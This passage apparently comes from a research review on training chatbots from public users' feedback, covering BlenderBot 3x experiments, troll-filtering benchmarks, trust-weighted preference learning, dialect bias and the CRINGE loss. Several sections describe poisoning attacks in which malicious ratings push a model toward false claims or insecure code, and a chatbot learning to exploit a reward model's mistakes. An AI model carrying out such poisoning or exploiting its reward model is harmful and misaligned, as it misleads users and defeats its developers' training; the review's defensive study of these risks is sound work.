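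If a chatbot was already offensive at launch, refusing to train on its users' conversations won't fix it. A developer can check whether it was by keeping a copy of the launch model and giving it the messages that later drew offensive replies. If the copy responds just as badly, training on users' conversations didn't cause the problem.

### Imitating each side of the conversation

The BlenderBot 3x experiments included a controlled test of imitation. Xu and colleagues added four existing public dialogue datasets to the training data of the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3. In addition to this data, they trained one model to imitate all the human messages from the demonstration and another to imitate all the bot's messages. Neither model had any information about which messages were good.

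The researchers used their reward model to judge what share of each model's new replies were good. They also scored the replies on word overlap with replies that members of their lab had written.

| Training data | Replies scored good (%) | Word overlap with experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 data | 83.3 | 16.52 |
| Public dialogue datasets added | 82.9 | 16.29 |
| Public datasets and all human messages added | 79.0 | 15.27 |
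| Public datasets and all bot messages added | 84.2 | 16.63 |

Imitating the public's messages lowered the chatbot's share of good replies by 4.3 percentage points compared with the original model. The fall was 3.9 points compared with the model that had the same four public datasets, which is the fairer comparison. Imitating the bot's messages raised the share by 1.3 points compared with that same model, but this gain is small enough that it may be due to chance.

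These scores measure general quality, not only safety, so a reply could score badly for being off-topic, repetitive or nonsensical. The scores also came from a model, which disagreed with crowdworkers on about one in eight test messages. Xu and colleagues give no separate safety score for the two imitation models, so these scores don't show that copying users made the chatbot more abusive.

Abuse probably explains only part of the decline. Crowdworkers judged 33.6 percent of the human messages in the demonstration to be bad, but only 10.3 percent to be inappropriate. Slightly more, 10.7 percent, were bad because they ignored what the bot had just said. Even good human messages, such as the user's half of the rice conversation, may be poor models for a chatbot. Meta could have separated these effects by removing only the inappropriate human messages and retraining. If the score had stayed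 near 79, abuse would not have been the main cause.

*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence about toxicity. In its simulation, training chatbots on toxic user messages could make them give toxic replies even to polite messages. Software simulated the users, and the chatbots were far smaller than today's, so the results don't show how often this would happen with a current product. They do show that a chatbot can learn abuse by imitating some users and repeat it to others who wrote none. Nobody has established that this part of the Tay story is true.

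According to Weeks and colleagues, chatbots that train on their own conversations normally imitate only the user's side, because imitating the bot's side could reinforce its mistakes. If the 1.1 percent rate that crowdworkers found holds for all 2.76 million bot messages in the demonstration, about 30,000 of them were inappropriate. A model trained on every bot message learns to imitate these too.

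The score nevertheless rose slightly, perhaps because the small model in the experiment was learning from a much larger one. The public had mostly talked to the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3. A safety classifier had also replaced many of the larger model's unsafe drafts before they reached the logs. A chatbot that imitated its own unfiltered replies would have neither advantage, and might well repeat more of its mistakes.

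In the LIGHT role-playing game, by contrast, the players' lines were the better training material. The results may differ because of which side wrote better. LIGHT's players were writing the kind of lines the model was supposed to write. In the BlenderBot 3 demonstration, crowdworkers judged 83.1 percent of the bot's messages to be good, compared with 66.3 percent of the humans'.

A hostile conversation may contain no reply worth imitating, because the user is abusive and the chatbot may agree or answer with an insult of its own. *Optimus* (2025), a proposed defence against the toxicity that chatbots pick up in fine-tuning, recommends that chatbots deflect toxic messages and remind users to be polite. If the logs contain no such reply, the developer has to either have someone write one or keep only the prompt and get a new answer from a stronger model.

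A developer who wants to keep the original replies has to separate the good ones from the bad. Users' ratings are a cheap way to do this if the developer can tell which users to trust.

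## Telling helpful users from trolls

A thumbs down can come from a user who received bad advice or from one who wants to teach the chatbot that good advice is bad. A single rating doesn't show which. But people who give false feedback on purpose tend to do it more than once, so a developer can look at everything a user has sent before deciding whether to trust one rating. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues tested whether this works better than judging each message separately.

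### The SafetyMix benchmark

Researchers can measure how well a filter finds false labels only if they know which labels are false, so Ju and colleagues created the false labels themselves. They took messages from the 2019 Build it Break it Fix it collection, which were already reliably labeled safe or unsafe, and divided them among invented users, about ten messages each. They then falsified some users' labels and called the resulting benchmark SafetyMix.

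In each experiment, half the users are helpers, who label everything correctly, and the other half are trolls of a single type. The "difficult" messages in the table come from the part of the collection in which crowdworkers tried to fool a classifier.

| Troll type | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Master | Difficult | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Lazy | Ordinary | Random 80% of the time |
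| Safe | Ordinary and difficult | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe | Ordinary and difficult | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight | Difficult, and all unsafe | Always "safe" |

Each experiment used only 200 training messages, from about 20 users, because more data would have made the task too easy. The researchers used another 24 messages to choose each method's settings. They trained a small safety classifier on the users' labels and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. Safe and unsafe messages counted equally in the error rate, so a classifier that labelled everything safe would have an error rate of 50 percent.

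When all the users were helpers, the classifier's error rate was 4 percent. Standard trolls raised it to 31 percent. They made up half the users and gave false labels 80 percent of the time, so about 40 percent of the training labels were wrong. The researchers could remove exactly the trolls' data only because they had created the trolls. Removing it lowered the error rate to 8 percent, which was still above 4 percent because the classifier had less data to learn from.

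### Removing messages and removing users

A developer with real logs doesn't know which labels are false, but can compare each label with a model's prediction. A model trained on all the data might memorise the false labels and reproduce them, so Ju and colleagues used cross-validation. They divided the training data into several parts and, for each part, trained a model on the others. That model then predicted the labels of the messages in the part left out.

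Per-example removal deletes every message whose label disagrees with the prediction. Per-user removal deletes all of a user's messages if the user's share of disagreements exceeds a threshold. Per-user-plus-example removal applies per-user removal first, then deletes any remaining message whose label disagrees with the prediction.

Judging users by all their labels can separate helpers from trolls better than judging each message alone. Suppose the model's predictions are right 70 percent of the time. Deleting every message where the prediction disagrees with the user's label would remove 62 percent of a standard troll's messages, but also 30 percent of a helper's good ones. If each user has ten labels, removing only users with at least six disagreements would remove about 68 percent of the trolls and only 5 percent of the helpers. This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent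 of one another, which real mistakes often aren't.

The table gives the classifier's error rate, in percent, after training with each method. Flipping reverses a label that disagrees with the classifier's prediction instead of deleting the message. Soft bootstrapping keeps every message but trains the classifier on a blend of the user's label and its own prediction.

| Method | Helpers only | Standard | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
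|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4 | 31 | 29 | 21 | 22 | 16 | 21 |
| Per-example flipping | 6 | 23 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 11 | 29 |
| Per-example removal | 5 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4 | 24 | 28 | 16 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Per-user removal | 6 | 23 | 23 | 20 | 21 | 13 | 38 |
| Per-user-plus-example removal | 5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| Soft per-user removal | 4 | 15 | 14 | 17 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
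| Perfect removal | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Ju and colleagues conclude that information about the user is crucial, but it helped only in combination with checks on single messages. Against standard trolls, the error was 23 percent with per-user removal alone and 19 percent with per-example removal. They explain that trolls also label some messages correctly, so deleting everything a troll sent discards good data. Per-user removal also leaves in the false labels of any troll it misses. The combined filter, which checks those labels one by one, caught 83 percent of the standard trolls' bad examples, compared with 69 percent for per-user removal, and cut the error to 12 percent.

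When all the users were helpers, the combined filter raised the error from 4 to 5 percent by deleting good data. This matters because few real services would have as many trolls as helpers. If one user in 20 were a standard troll, only 4 percent of the labels would be false, and the filter might do more harm than good. Ju and colleagues don't report how their filters perform with so few trolls.

### A score for each message

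Soft per-user removal decides on each message separately, but takes the user's other messages into account. It gives a message $x$ the score

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g(\text{the user's other examples}),$$

where

$$f(x) = yp + (1-y)(1-p).$$

Here $y$ is the user's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and $p$ is the predicted probability that the message is unsafe. So $f$ is the probability the model assigns to the user's label, and $g$ is the average of $f$ over the user's other examples. The developer chooses the weight $\alpha$ and removes messages that score below a threshold.

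Suppose two users each label a message as unsafe, the model gives that label a probability of 0.6, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the first user's other examples average 0.15, the message scores $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.375$. If the second user's average 0.9, it scores 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer drops the first user's label and keeps the second's, even though the labels are the same.

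Ju and colleagues say that setting $\alpha$ to 0 turns this into the per-example method. That contradicts their formula, which gives no weight to the message when $\alpha = 0$ and no weight to the user's other examples when $\alpha = 1$. The remark would be right if $\alpha$ were the weight on the other examples, so they may have swapped the weights in some of their experiments.

The soft method did no damage when everyone was a helper, but it barely helped against unsafe trolls. This may be partly because the researchers chose its settings using only 24 messages, some of which trolls had labelled.

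### Why gaslight trolls defeat the filters

No filter worked better against gaslight trolls than training on unfiltered data, and most made the classifier worse. Its error was 21 percent without a filter and 28 percent after per-user-plus-example removal.

The filters depend on a model to detect false labels. Gaslight trolls send only disguised insults and label them "safe", while the helpers in this experiment send none. Every disguised insult is therefore labeled "safe", whichever part of the data a model trains on. The model tends to give these insults the same label, and per-example removal caught only 12 percent of the trolls' false labels.

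About 71 percent of the examples it removed were good ones. These probably included many of the helpers' unsafe messages, because a model that has learned to label insults safe will also disagree with helpers who correctly label them unsafe. The classifier learns what an unsafe message looks like only from the helpers' messages, so losing even a few could do a lot of damage. Ju and colleagues suggest more tentatively that the problem comes from difficult messages and one-sided labels.

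This doesn't explain why per-user removal did worst. On average, it removed 63 percent of the trolls' examples and no examples from helpful users, yet the error rose to 38 percent. The published figures are averages over ten runs, so a few very bad runs may account for the high error.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reproduces a real logged conversation in which a user praises a chatbot for its answer to a jailbreak. If the developer treats that praise as evidence of a good answer, training will encourage similar answers.

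One possible remedy is to give the checking model correctly labelled examples from another source, such as the disguised insults that crowdworkers wrote in 2019, though these would help less with jailbreaks.

### A test on messages to BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 messages that the public sent to BlenderBot 3, from 81 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged by majority vote whether each message was a good response. Soft per-user removal found the bad messages better than per-example removal did at several values of $\alpha$, but the researchers published this result only as a graph.

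The test is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't involve false feedback. The users had not labelled their messages as safe or unsafe, so the researchers replaced $f$ with an existing classifier's estimate that the message was safe. They therefore tested whether a user's other messages help to identify a bad message, but not whether those messages reveal a false rating or whether a chatbot trained on the filtered data is safer.

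Bad messages and false ratings don't always come from the same people. A user who swears at a chatbot because it gave his daughter the wrong dose of medicine is making an accurate complaint. A developer who scores users by their language would discard the complaint.

The sample also has fewer than seven messages per conversation. If most users appear in only one conversation, the test shows that hostile messages tend to occur together in a conversation, but not that the same person will be hostile in a later one. To use a longer record, a developer has to recognise returning users, which is difficult on a service without accounts, and most of WildChat's users had only one conversation. BlenderBot 3's users left most of its messages unrated, so a developer would have to judge many real users on far fewer labels than SafetyMix's ten.

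### Estimating reliability during training

Meta later denoised the ratings that it used to train BlenderBot 3x's reward model. Some newer methods estimate each person's reliability while the language model itself is learning. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply this to comparisons in which a person says which of two replies is better. If the model gives that choice a probability $p$ of being right, and the person's estimated reliability is $r$, then the method's confidence in the choice is

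$$w = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)(1-r)}.$$

If $p$ is 0.6, a choice by someone with a reliability of 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.93. The same choice by someone with a reliability of 0.2 gets only 0.27, so training pushes the model mostly towards the reply that person rejected. The method then updates each person's reliability to the average confidence in their choices, and repeats the process as the model learns. Unlike per-user removal, this method doesn't need to discard anyone's data.

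Using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Cao and colleagues report gains of up to 7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how often people would prefer one model's answers to another's. This is evidence that the method copes with unreliable annotators, but the test measures general quality, not resistance to trolls.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each person a trust value that can be negative. Someone who always prefers the worse reply is as informative as someone who always prefers the better one, provided the developer knows to reverse their choices. In their model, the probability that person $k$ prefers an option with reward $R_1$ to one with reward $R_2$ is

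$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(R_1-R_2)}},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is that person's trust value (a different quantity from the $\alpha$ in the soft score). It moves towards zero if the choices look random and below zero if they are consistently backwards.

The formula gives the same probabilities if every reward and every trust value changes sign, so the data fit equally well if the supposed helpers and trolls are swapped. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable people outnumber adversarial ones. In their synthetic experiments with a reliable majority, the method chose the right one of these two readings about 99 percent of the time. They also tested it on simulated robot control, where success is much easier to define than a good chatbot reply.

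SafetyMix's filters also need most labels to be true. If trolls lie 80 percent of the time, most labels will be false once trolls supply more than 62.5 percent of them. An organised group that floods a new chatbot, as Tay's attackers did, might reach that share on the subjects it cares about.

### Poisoning a model with ratings

Trolls can do damage even when helpers outnumber them. Data poisoning means adding false examples to training data to change what a model learns, and several studies have tried it with human feedback. Some attacks need more access than a member of the public has. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes one called RankPoison, in which a malicious annotator reverses preference labels to make a model write longer answers.

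*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that an ordinary user could get a model to favour false claims using only prompts and ratings. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then rates that statement favourably. In a simulation with 2,000 training examples, a tenth of them malicious, a small model went from choosing false claims about an invented animal 5 percent of the time to 65 percent on two-option questions.

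The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 malicious ratings about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent before training. They suggest that the malicious examples all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them. If so, having many honest users gives little protection against someone who concentrates on a subject that few others discuss.

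The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False claims about the invented animal and the news had no effect on these answers in most tests, including some with 2,000 malicious ratings. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, only 16 percent of the answers contained the false claim. Insecure programming was an exception, since 60 percent of the model's solutions contained the flaw the malicious ratings had encouraged. Both models in the study had about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers couldn't test the safeguards of commercial services. So the study shows a weakness in the training method, but it doesn't show that one user could do this to ChatGPT.

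A developer could limit how many ratings from one account to use in training, or look for accounts that repeatedly rate the same claim. SafetyMix doesn't test defences like these because its trolls are numerous, have about ten labels each, and don't coordinate around a subject.

General quality tests may miss the damage from malicious feedback. *SAFER* (2025) reversed between 0.5 and 5 percent of the labels in a preference dataset, choosing examples with features that were important for safety. The reward model became much worse at judging safety but kept its ability to judge ordinary chat. An attacker would need access to the dataset to choose labels this carefully, but the result is a reason to test safety separately after training on feedback.

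Checking examples one at a time can also fail against deliberate attacks. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors on poisoned preference data for image generators. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean examples, the best detector caught 8.6 percent of the poisoned ones, hardly better than flagging at random.

Many defences were designed without attackers in mind. Unlike random mistakes, an attacker's false labels don't partly cancel each other out. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that work on training with stored preferences has mostly assumed random mistakes, and proposes a method that can withstand a limited number of deliberately reversed labels.

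### Users who lie about one subject

A user can also build up a good record and lie only on the topics they want to influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers people who misreport their preferences to pull a model towards their own views. Someone might rate recipes and code honestly but mark down every balanced answer about an election. An average over all their ratings would make this person look trustworthy.

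Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) argue in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* that a developer should estimate trust separately for each kind of situation. But ratings alone may not be enough. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer one answer about an election and 30 percent prefer another. The ratings would look the same whether the 70 percent were honest and the 30 percent lying, or the reverse, so no way of averaging them can reveal the better answer.

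The formal proof doesn't quite establish this. All the raters agree in only one of its two cases, so a developer could tell the cases apart. The informal argument still holds if the developer doesn't know in advance which group is honest.

They propose checking a small random sample of cases against the truth and using these audits to learn whom to trust on which subject. In simulations, this method found the right answers even when 80 percent of the raters were adversarial. For a chatbot, paid experts would have to do the audits, so controlled data could help a developer decide which public ratings to believe. Audits are harder for political questions, where experts may disagree too.

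Another way to check a source of feedback is to have it rate replies whose quality is already known. *Bait* (2026) does this for users who train a model with their own scoring function. The method mixes known harmful replies with the model's own replies and compares their average scores. If the harmful replies score higher, it reverses the sign of every score in the group, so that training discourages what the user tried to reward. A public chatbot shouldn't show people harmful replies as a test, but it could occasionally show a harmless answer with an obvious mistake. Users who repeatedly approve these answers are either careless or lying. The drawback is that honest users would also get some deliberately bad answers.

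### The cost of excluding sincere users

Ghasemi and Crowley show that, in their model, trusting a dishonest rater is worse than distrusting an honest one, because false ratings keep pulling the estimate in the wrong direction however much data arrives, while ignoring honest ratings only slows learning. This argument for strict filters assumes that every honest rater is reporting the same truth. If the people a filter excludes differ from the rest in their language or opinions, excluding them changes what the model learns.

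Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this with two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified careless or dishonest annotators, or "spammers". In one, 123 people judged whether 350 items were harmful, and 15 percent of the people were spammers. The other is a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 19 percent of whom were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues applied three common methods for finding unreliable annotators from their answers.

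The methods often removed sincere people who disagreed with the majority. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5 percent of the annotators, although there were far more spammers than that. Removing more people eventually moved the average answer further from the genuine annotators' average. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer.

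Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Spammers who repeat one answer are hard to catch by checking how often they agree with other people. In the BlenderBot 3 demonstration, crowdworkers judged only 1.1 percent of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, so a user who called every message appropriate would agree with them about 99 percent of the time. A sincere user with a lower tolerance for offensive jokes would look less reliable. A developer could instead check how users rate messages known to be inappropriate, but a user who rated ten random messages would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing one.

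A classifier may also misjudge people because they write in a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flag text with features of African American English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on the same prompts and replies in mainstream English and in a machine translation into African American Language, their term for the dialect. All 17 matched the preferred choices less often in the dialect, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

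All the models also gave lower scores to the translated replies. Unnatural translation may explain part of this, because the results were mixed for texts that people had written. Six models scored the mainstream versions of those texts significantly higher, and nine scored the dialect versions higher. Reward models clearly make more mistakes with the translated dialect, but there is weaker evidence that they generally give lower scores to the dialect itself.

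Scoring users by combining weak evidence from many messages helps expose trolls, but it can also magnify a modest bias in the classifier. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of most people's harmless messages but 10 percent of a dialect speaker's, and the developer excludes anyone with at least three flagged messages out of 20. This would exclude about 8 percent of most harmless users and 32 percent of harmless dialect speakers. These rates are invented, but the effect is general. The classifier then gets fewer examples of the dialect to learn from, so its mistakes may persist.

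Some methods are designed to preserve the views of groups that disagree. *NUTMEG* (2025) separates systematic disagreement between groups from careless answers. In simulations, it recovered both the majority's and the minority's views, even with a quarter as much data from the minority, but it became less accurate when there were very few minority annotators or many careless ones. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree with one another and models each group's judgements. These methods suit sincere disagreement about what is offensive, but organised trolls also agree with one another, so a developer needs evidence beyond the pattern of answers, such as an audit of what each group is saying.

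When developers exclude a user they distrust, they can discard the user's ratings but keep the questions. If the user was sincere, the chatbot can still learn from their questions and dialect, though not from their ratings. Paid readers can also review a random sample of excluded users and count how many were sincere, preferably counting each language and dialect separately.

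## Turning users' reactions into a training signal

Ratings can be wrong even after a developer has excluded the trolls. A sincere user may mark down a good answer because it was unwelcome, or praise a bad one because nothing in it looked wrong. Meta paid crowdworkers to judge replies that BlenderBot 3's users had already rated, which let it measure how often the two groups disagreed.

### What a rating is worth

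Xu and colleagues sampled replies with each kind of rating, as well as replies with none, and had three crowdworkers judge each one by majority vote.

| User's rating | Replies checked | Good according to crowdworkers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,207 | 82.5 |
| Thumbs up | 2,965 | 89.7 |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8 |
| Thumbs down, off-topic | 1,495 | 38.4 |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 1,515 | 53.2 |
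| Thumbs down, other reason | 1,390 | 70.5 |

Crowdworkers thought 45.8 percent of the replies that users had called inappropriate were good. If we weight each reason for a thumbs down by how often users chose it, crowdworkers thought about 49 percent of all thumbs-down replies were good.

A thumbs down is still more informative than a thumbs up. Most replies were good, so a thumbs up raises the chance that a reply was good by only 7 percentage points, while a thumbs down lowers it by more than 30. A developer who pays people to check disliked replies will find a bad one about half the time, compared with about one time in six for unrated replies.

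These figures don't show that users were wrong half the time, because a user knows what she wanted from the conversation, while a crowdworker has to guess. Three crowdworkers may also see nothing wrong with a remark that offended the user. The safety classifier had probably already blocked the most blatant replies, so many of the ones users reported as inappropriate may have been borderline. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the general difficulty of judging conversation.

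Complaints were about as accurate in adversarial conversations as in standard ones. Crowdworkers approved of 35.6 and 38.8 percent, respectively, of the replies that users called off-topic. Praise was a weaker signal. In standard conversations, 91.7 percent of liked replies were good, compared with 84.8 percent of unrated ones. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 80.9 and 76.6 percent. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from hostile users is genuine, which is another reason to judge users' ratings separately from their language.

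### Users' ratings against paid judgements

The researchers then trained the same kind of reward model on different sets of labels and measured how often each one correctly labelled messages from the demonstration as good or bad.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7 |
| Users' ratings, without unreliable users | 82.0 |
| Crowdworkers' judgements | 88.8 |
| Crowdworkers' judgements and the filtered ratings | 89.2 |

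A model trained on 22,928 judgements from paid crowdworkers made about two-fifths fewer errors than one trained on 94,428 ratings from users. Removing unreliable users helped a little. Adding the users' ratings to the paid judgements made almost no difference. The gain was 0.4 points, or about seven messages in a test set of at most about 1,800.

Crowdworkers also supplied the test labels, which favours the model that learned from crowdworkers. If users and crowdworkers want different things from a chatbot, a model that predicts users' opinions perfectly would still get some answers wrong on this test. Users rated only the bot's messages, while crowdworkers judged messages from both sides of the conversation. A fairer comparison would also test each model on ratings from users whose data it had not trained on.

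Even so, the result strongly supports paying people to judge real conversations. Both sets of labels were for messages from the same demonstration, so the difference comes from who judged them. The public supplied conversations that crowdworkers would not have written, but paid people were better at labelling them. Users' ratings can still help a developer decide which replies to have checked.

### The CRINGE loss

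A reward model produces labels, and the developer still has to train the chatbot on them. Ordinary fine-tuning works for good replies because it makes them more probable. For bad replies, Xu and colleagues used a method from *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022). "Cringe" stands for "contrastive iterative negative generation".

A language model scores every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The simplest way to discourage a bad token is to lower its probability, but this doesn't control which tokens become more probable instead. The CRINGE loss therefore contrasts each token of a bad reply with an alternative. It takes the model's $k$ highest-scoring tokens at that point, leaves out the bad one, and samples one of the rest according to their probabilities.

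Let $s^-$ be the score of the bad token and $s^*$ the score of the alternative. If these were the only two tokens available, the model would choose the alternative with probability

$$\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+e^{s^-}}.$$

This is the formula that reward models use to compare two replies, applied to two tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s^*}$ gives a simpler form:

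$$L_{\text{CRINGE}} = -\log\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+e^{s^-}} = \log\left(1+e^{\,s^- - s^*}\right).$$

Suppose the alternative scores 2. The loss is 1.31 if the bad token scores 3, 0.69 if it also scores 2, and 0.13 if it scores 0. The slope of the loss with respect to the bad token's score, $s^-$, also falls, from 0.73 at a score of 3 to 0.12 at a score of 0, so training has little further effect on a token once it scores well below the alternative.

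The full training objective adds this loss, multiplied by a weight the developer chooses, to the ordinary loss on good replies. After training, the model writes new replies to the same contexts, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the developer trains the model again on the enlarged set. This second round matters because the model's mistakes change as it learns, and complaints about replies it would no longer give add little useful training signal.

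Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model's alternative tokens are reasonable. Nobody checks them, so if a user calls immigrants parasites and the chatbot replies "They really are", the alternative to "They" might be "Yes", which is no better. The method also penalises every token in a bad reply, including harmless ones.

The researchers tested the method on an early 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, trained on existing safety data such as the Wikipedia comments and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. A classifier rated 59.4 percent of the original model's replies to toxic comments as safe. This rose to 94.5 percent after one round of CRINGE training and 99.9 percent after the full method. The last figure is partly circular because the same classifier had labelled the replies used in the later training, but the researchers also found strong results when they scored replies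 with Perspective.

In another experiment, a larger model learned from about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked its replies good or bad. Its average word overlap with good human replies rose from 14.9 to 17.8. The second round did not raise the average further, and it lowered the overlap from 18.4 to 17.8 on topics the model had not trained on. Adolphs and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model learned the training topics too closely. They also assumed that people label replies honestly, and warned that trolls would break this assumption with a public chatbot.

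### Training BlenderBot on good and bad replies

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of using the demonstration's feedback with the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3. The "main" reward model in the table learned from crowdworkers' judgements, filtered user ratings and older safety datasets.

| Replies the chatbot learned from | Scored good (%) | Word overlap with experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
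| None from the demonstration | 83.3 | 16.52 |
| Only those that users rated, with the users' labels | 85.1 | 15.22 |
| Labelled by a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5 | 16.78 |
| Labelled by the main reward model, good ones only | 90.3 | 16.64 |
| Labelled by the main reward model, good and bad | 90.4 | 17.48 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5 | 17.76 |

The paper's text also gives 90.4 percent for the second round, but this looks like a mistake, since 90.4 is the first round's score.

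The main reward model both labelled the training data and scored the trained chatbot. A chatbot trained on those labels learns to produce replies that the reward model rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. If the reward model tends to give higher scores to replies that end with a question, for example, the chatbot's score will rise as it asks more questions, whether or not people want them.

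Word overlap with experts' replies is a useful second measure because it is calculated without the reward model, so it isn't biased towards the reward model's mistakes. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of the chatbot's words that appear in the expert's reply with the share of the expert's words that appear in the chatbot's. The score is crude, because "throw it away" and "don't eat that rice" are equally good advice but have no words in common.

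Training directly on users' ratings raised the reward model's score by 1.8 points but lowered the overlap from 16.52 to 15.22, slightly below that of the model that had imitated every human message. Passing the same ratings through a reward model first gave much better results on both measures. The reward model labelled the unrated replies and smoothed out some of the users' inconsistencies, but Xu and colleagues didn't test these effects separately.

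The results are also encouraging for a developer who can't afford many paid judgements. Paid labels made the reward model far more accurate, but the chatbot trained with the users' reward model scored only 0.9 points lower than the one trained with the main reward model. That gap may overstate the real difference, since the main reward model scored a chatbot trained on its own labels. The difference in overlap was larger, at 16.78 against 17.48, so the paid labels probably improved the replies somewhat.

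Learning from bad replies raised the reward model's score only from 90.3 to 90.4 percent. The evidence for the CRINGE loss in this experiment is therefore the increase in overlap, from 16.64 to 17.48. The loss brought no gain with the four public dialogue datasets, which Xu and colleagues suspect were too different from the demonstration's conversations.

For the 175-billion-parameter version, the researchers used crowdworkers instead of automatic scores to judge replies. The crowdworkers rated 85.3 percent of the original model's replies as good, compared with 88.7, 90.9 and 94.4 percent after one, two and three rounds of training. The test used only 213 conversations, so the gain from one round to the next may be partly due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain the total gain of 9 points. The researchers also changed the method before the second round, adding rules for spotting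 repeated phrases and missing punctuation, and keeping only labels that the reward model gave with more than 80 percent confidence.

Users, like the crowdworkers, preferred the new model. They gave a thumbs up to 3.47 percent of its replies, compared with 2.12 percent of the original model's, and a thumbs down to 1.40 percent, compared with 1.63 percent. The ratings come from 957 conversations in which most replies got no rating, but they are valuable evidence because members of the public were rating the finished chatbots.

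These tests measured general quality. Learning from good and bad replies did not by itself make the smaller chatbot safer in hostile conversations, so Xu and colleagues developed separate safety training.

### Feedback in users' own words

Users who ignore the rating buttons often react in their next message. Researchers had tried to use these reactions before BlenderBot 3. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" from 2019 that estimated from a conversation whether the user was satisfied. If so, it saved the exchange as training data. Otherwise it asked the user for feedback. Satisfied users didn't have to rate anything, but the method relied on the chatbot to recognise when it had gone wrong.

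A message can contain much more information than a rating. A developer can learn from "No, the meeting is on Tuesday" which part of a reply was wrong and how to correct it. But the 2025 study *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found such feedback noisy and hard to use. In the study, a large model rewrote answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint or from scratch. A reward model rated the answers written from scratch higher. Wang and colleagues add that training on answers that had been improved after complaints helped somewhat on a test with short tasks, but helped only a little on more complex real requests.

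In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback was useful and the evaluation was at fault. They put a known mistake into each of 2,000 answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail, and generated feedback that explained how to fix it. Models then revised each answer with or without the feedback. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 answers from real conversations, using the complaints users had written.

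| Model and answers | Fixed without feedback (%) | Fixed with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted mistakes | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, planted mistakes | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26 | 53 |

Feedback helped both models, but it helped the smaller one more. In a smaller test with planted mistakes, Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2 percent of them without feedback. It fixed 59.5 percent when told only that something was wrong, 65.9 percent when told what the problem was, and 80.8 percent when the solution was explained. In this test, the information in a thumbs down gave about a third of the improvement that a full explanation did.

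The researchers then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which revision was better. With Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge chose the correct one in 54.6 percent of the cases with planted mistakes, but only 34 percent of those with real complaints. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes to style, which may have led the judge to prefer them. When shown an original answer beside a copy that differed only by the planted mistake, the judge almost always chose correctly. It seems to have missed mistakes mainly when the answers also differed in other ways.

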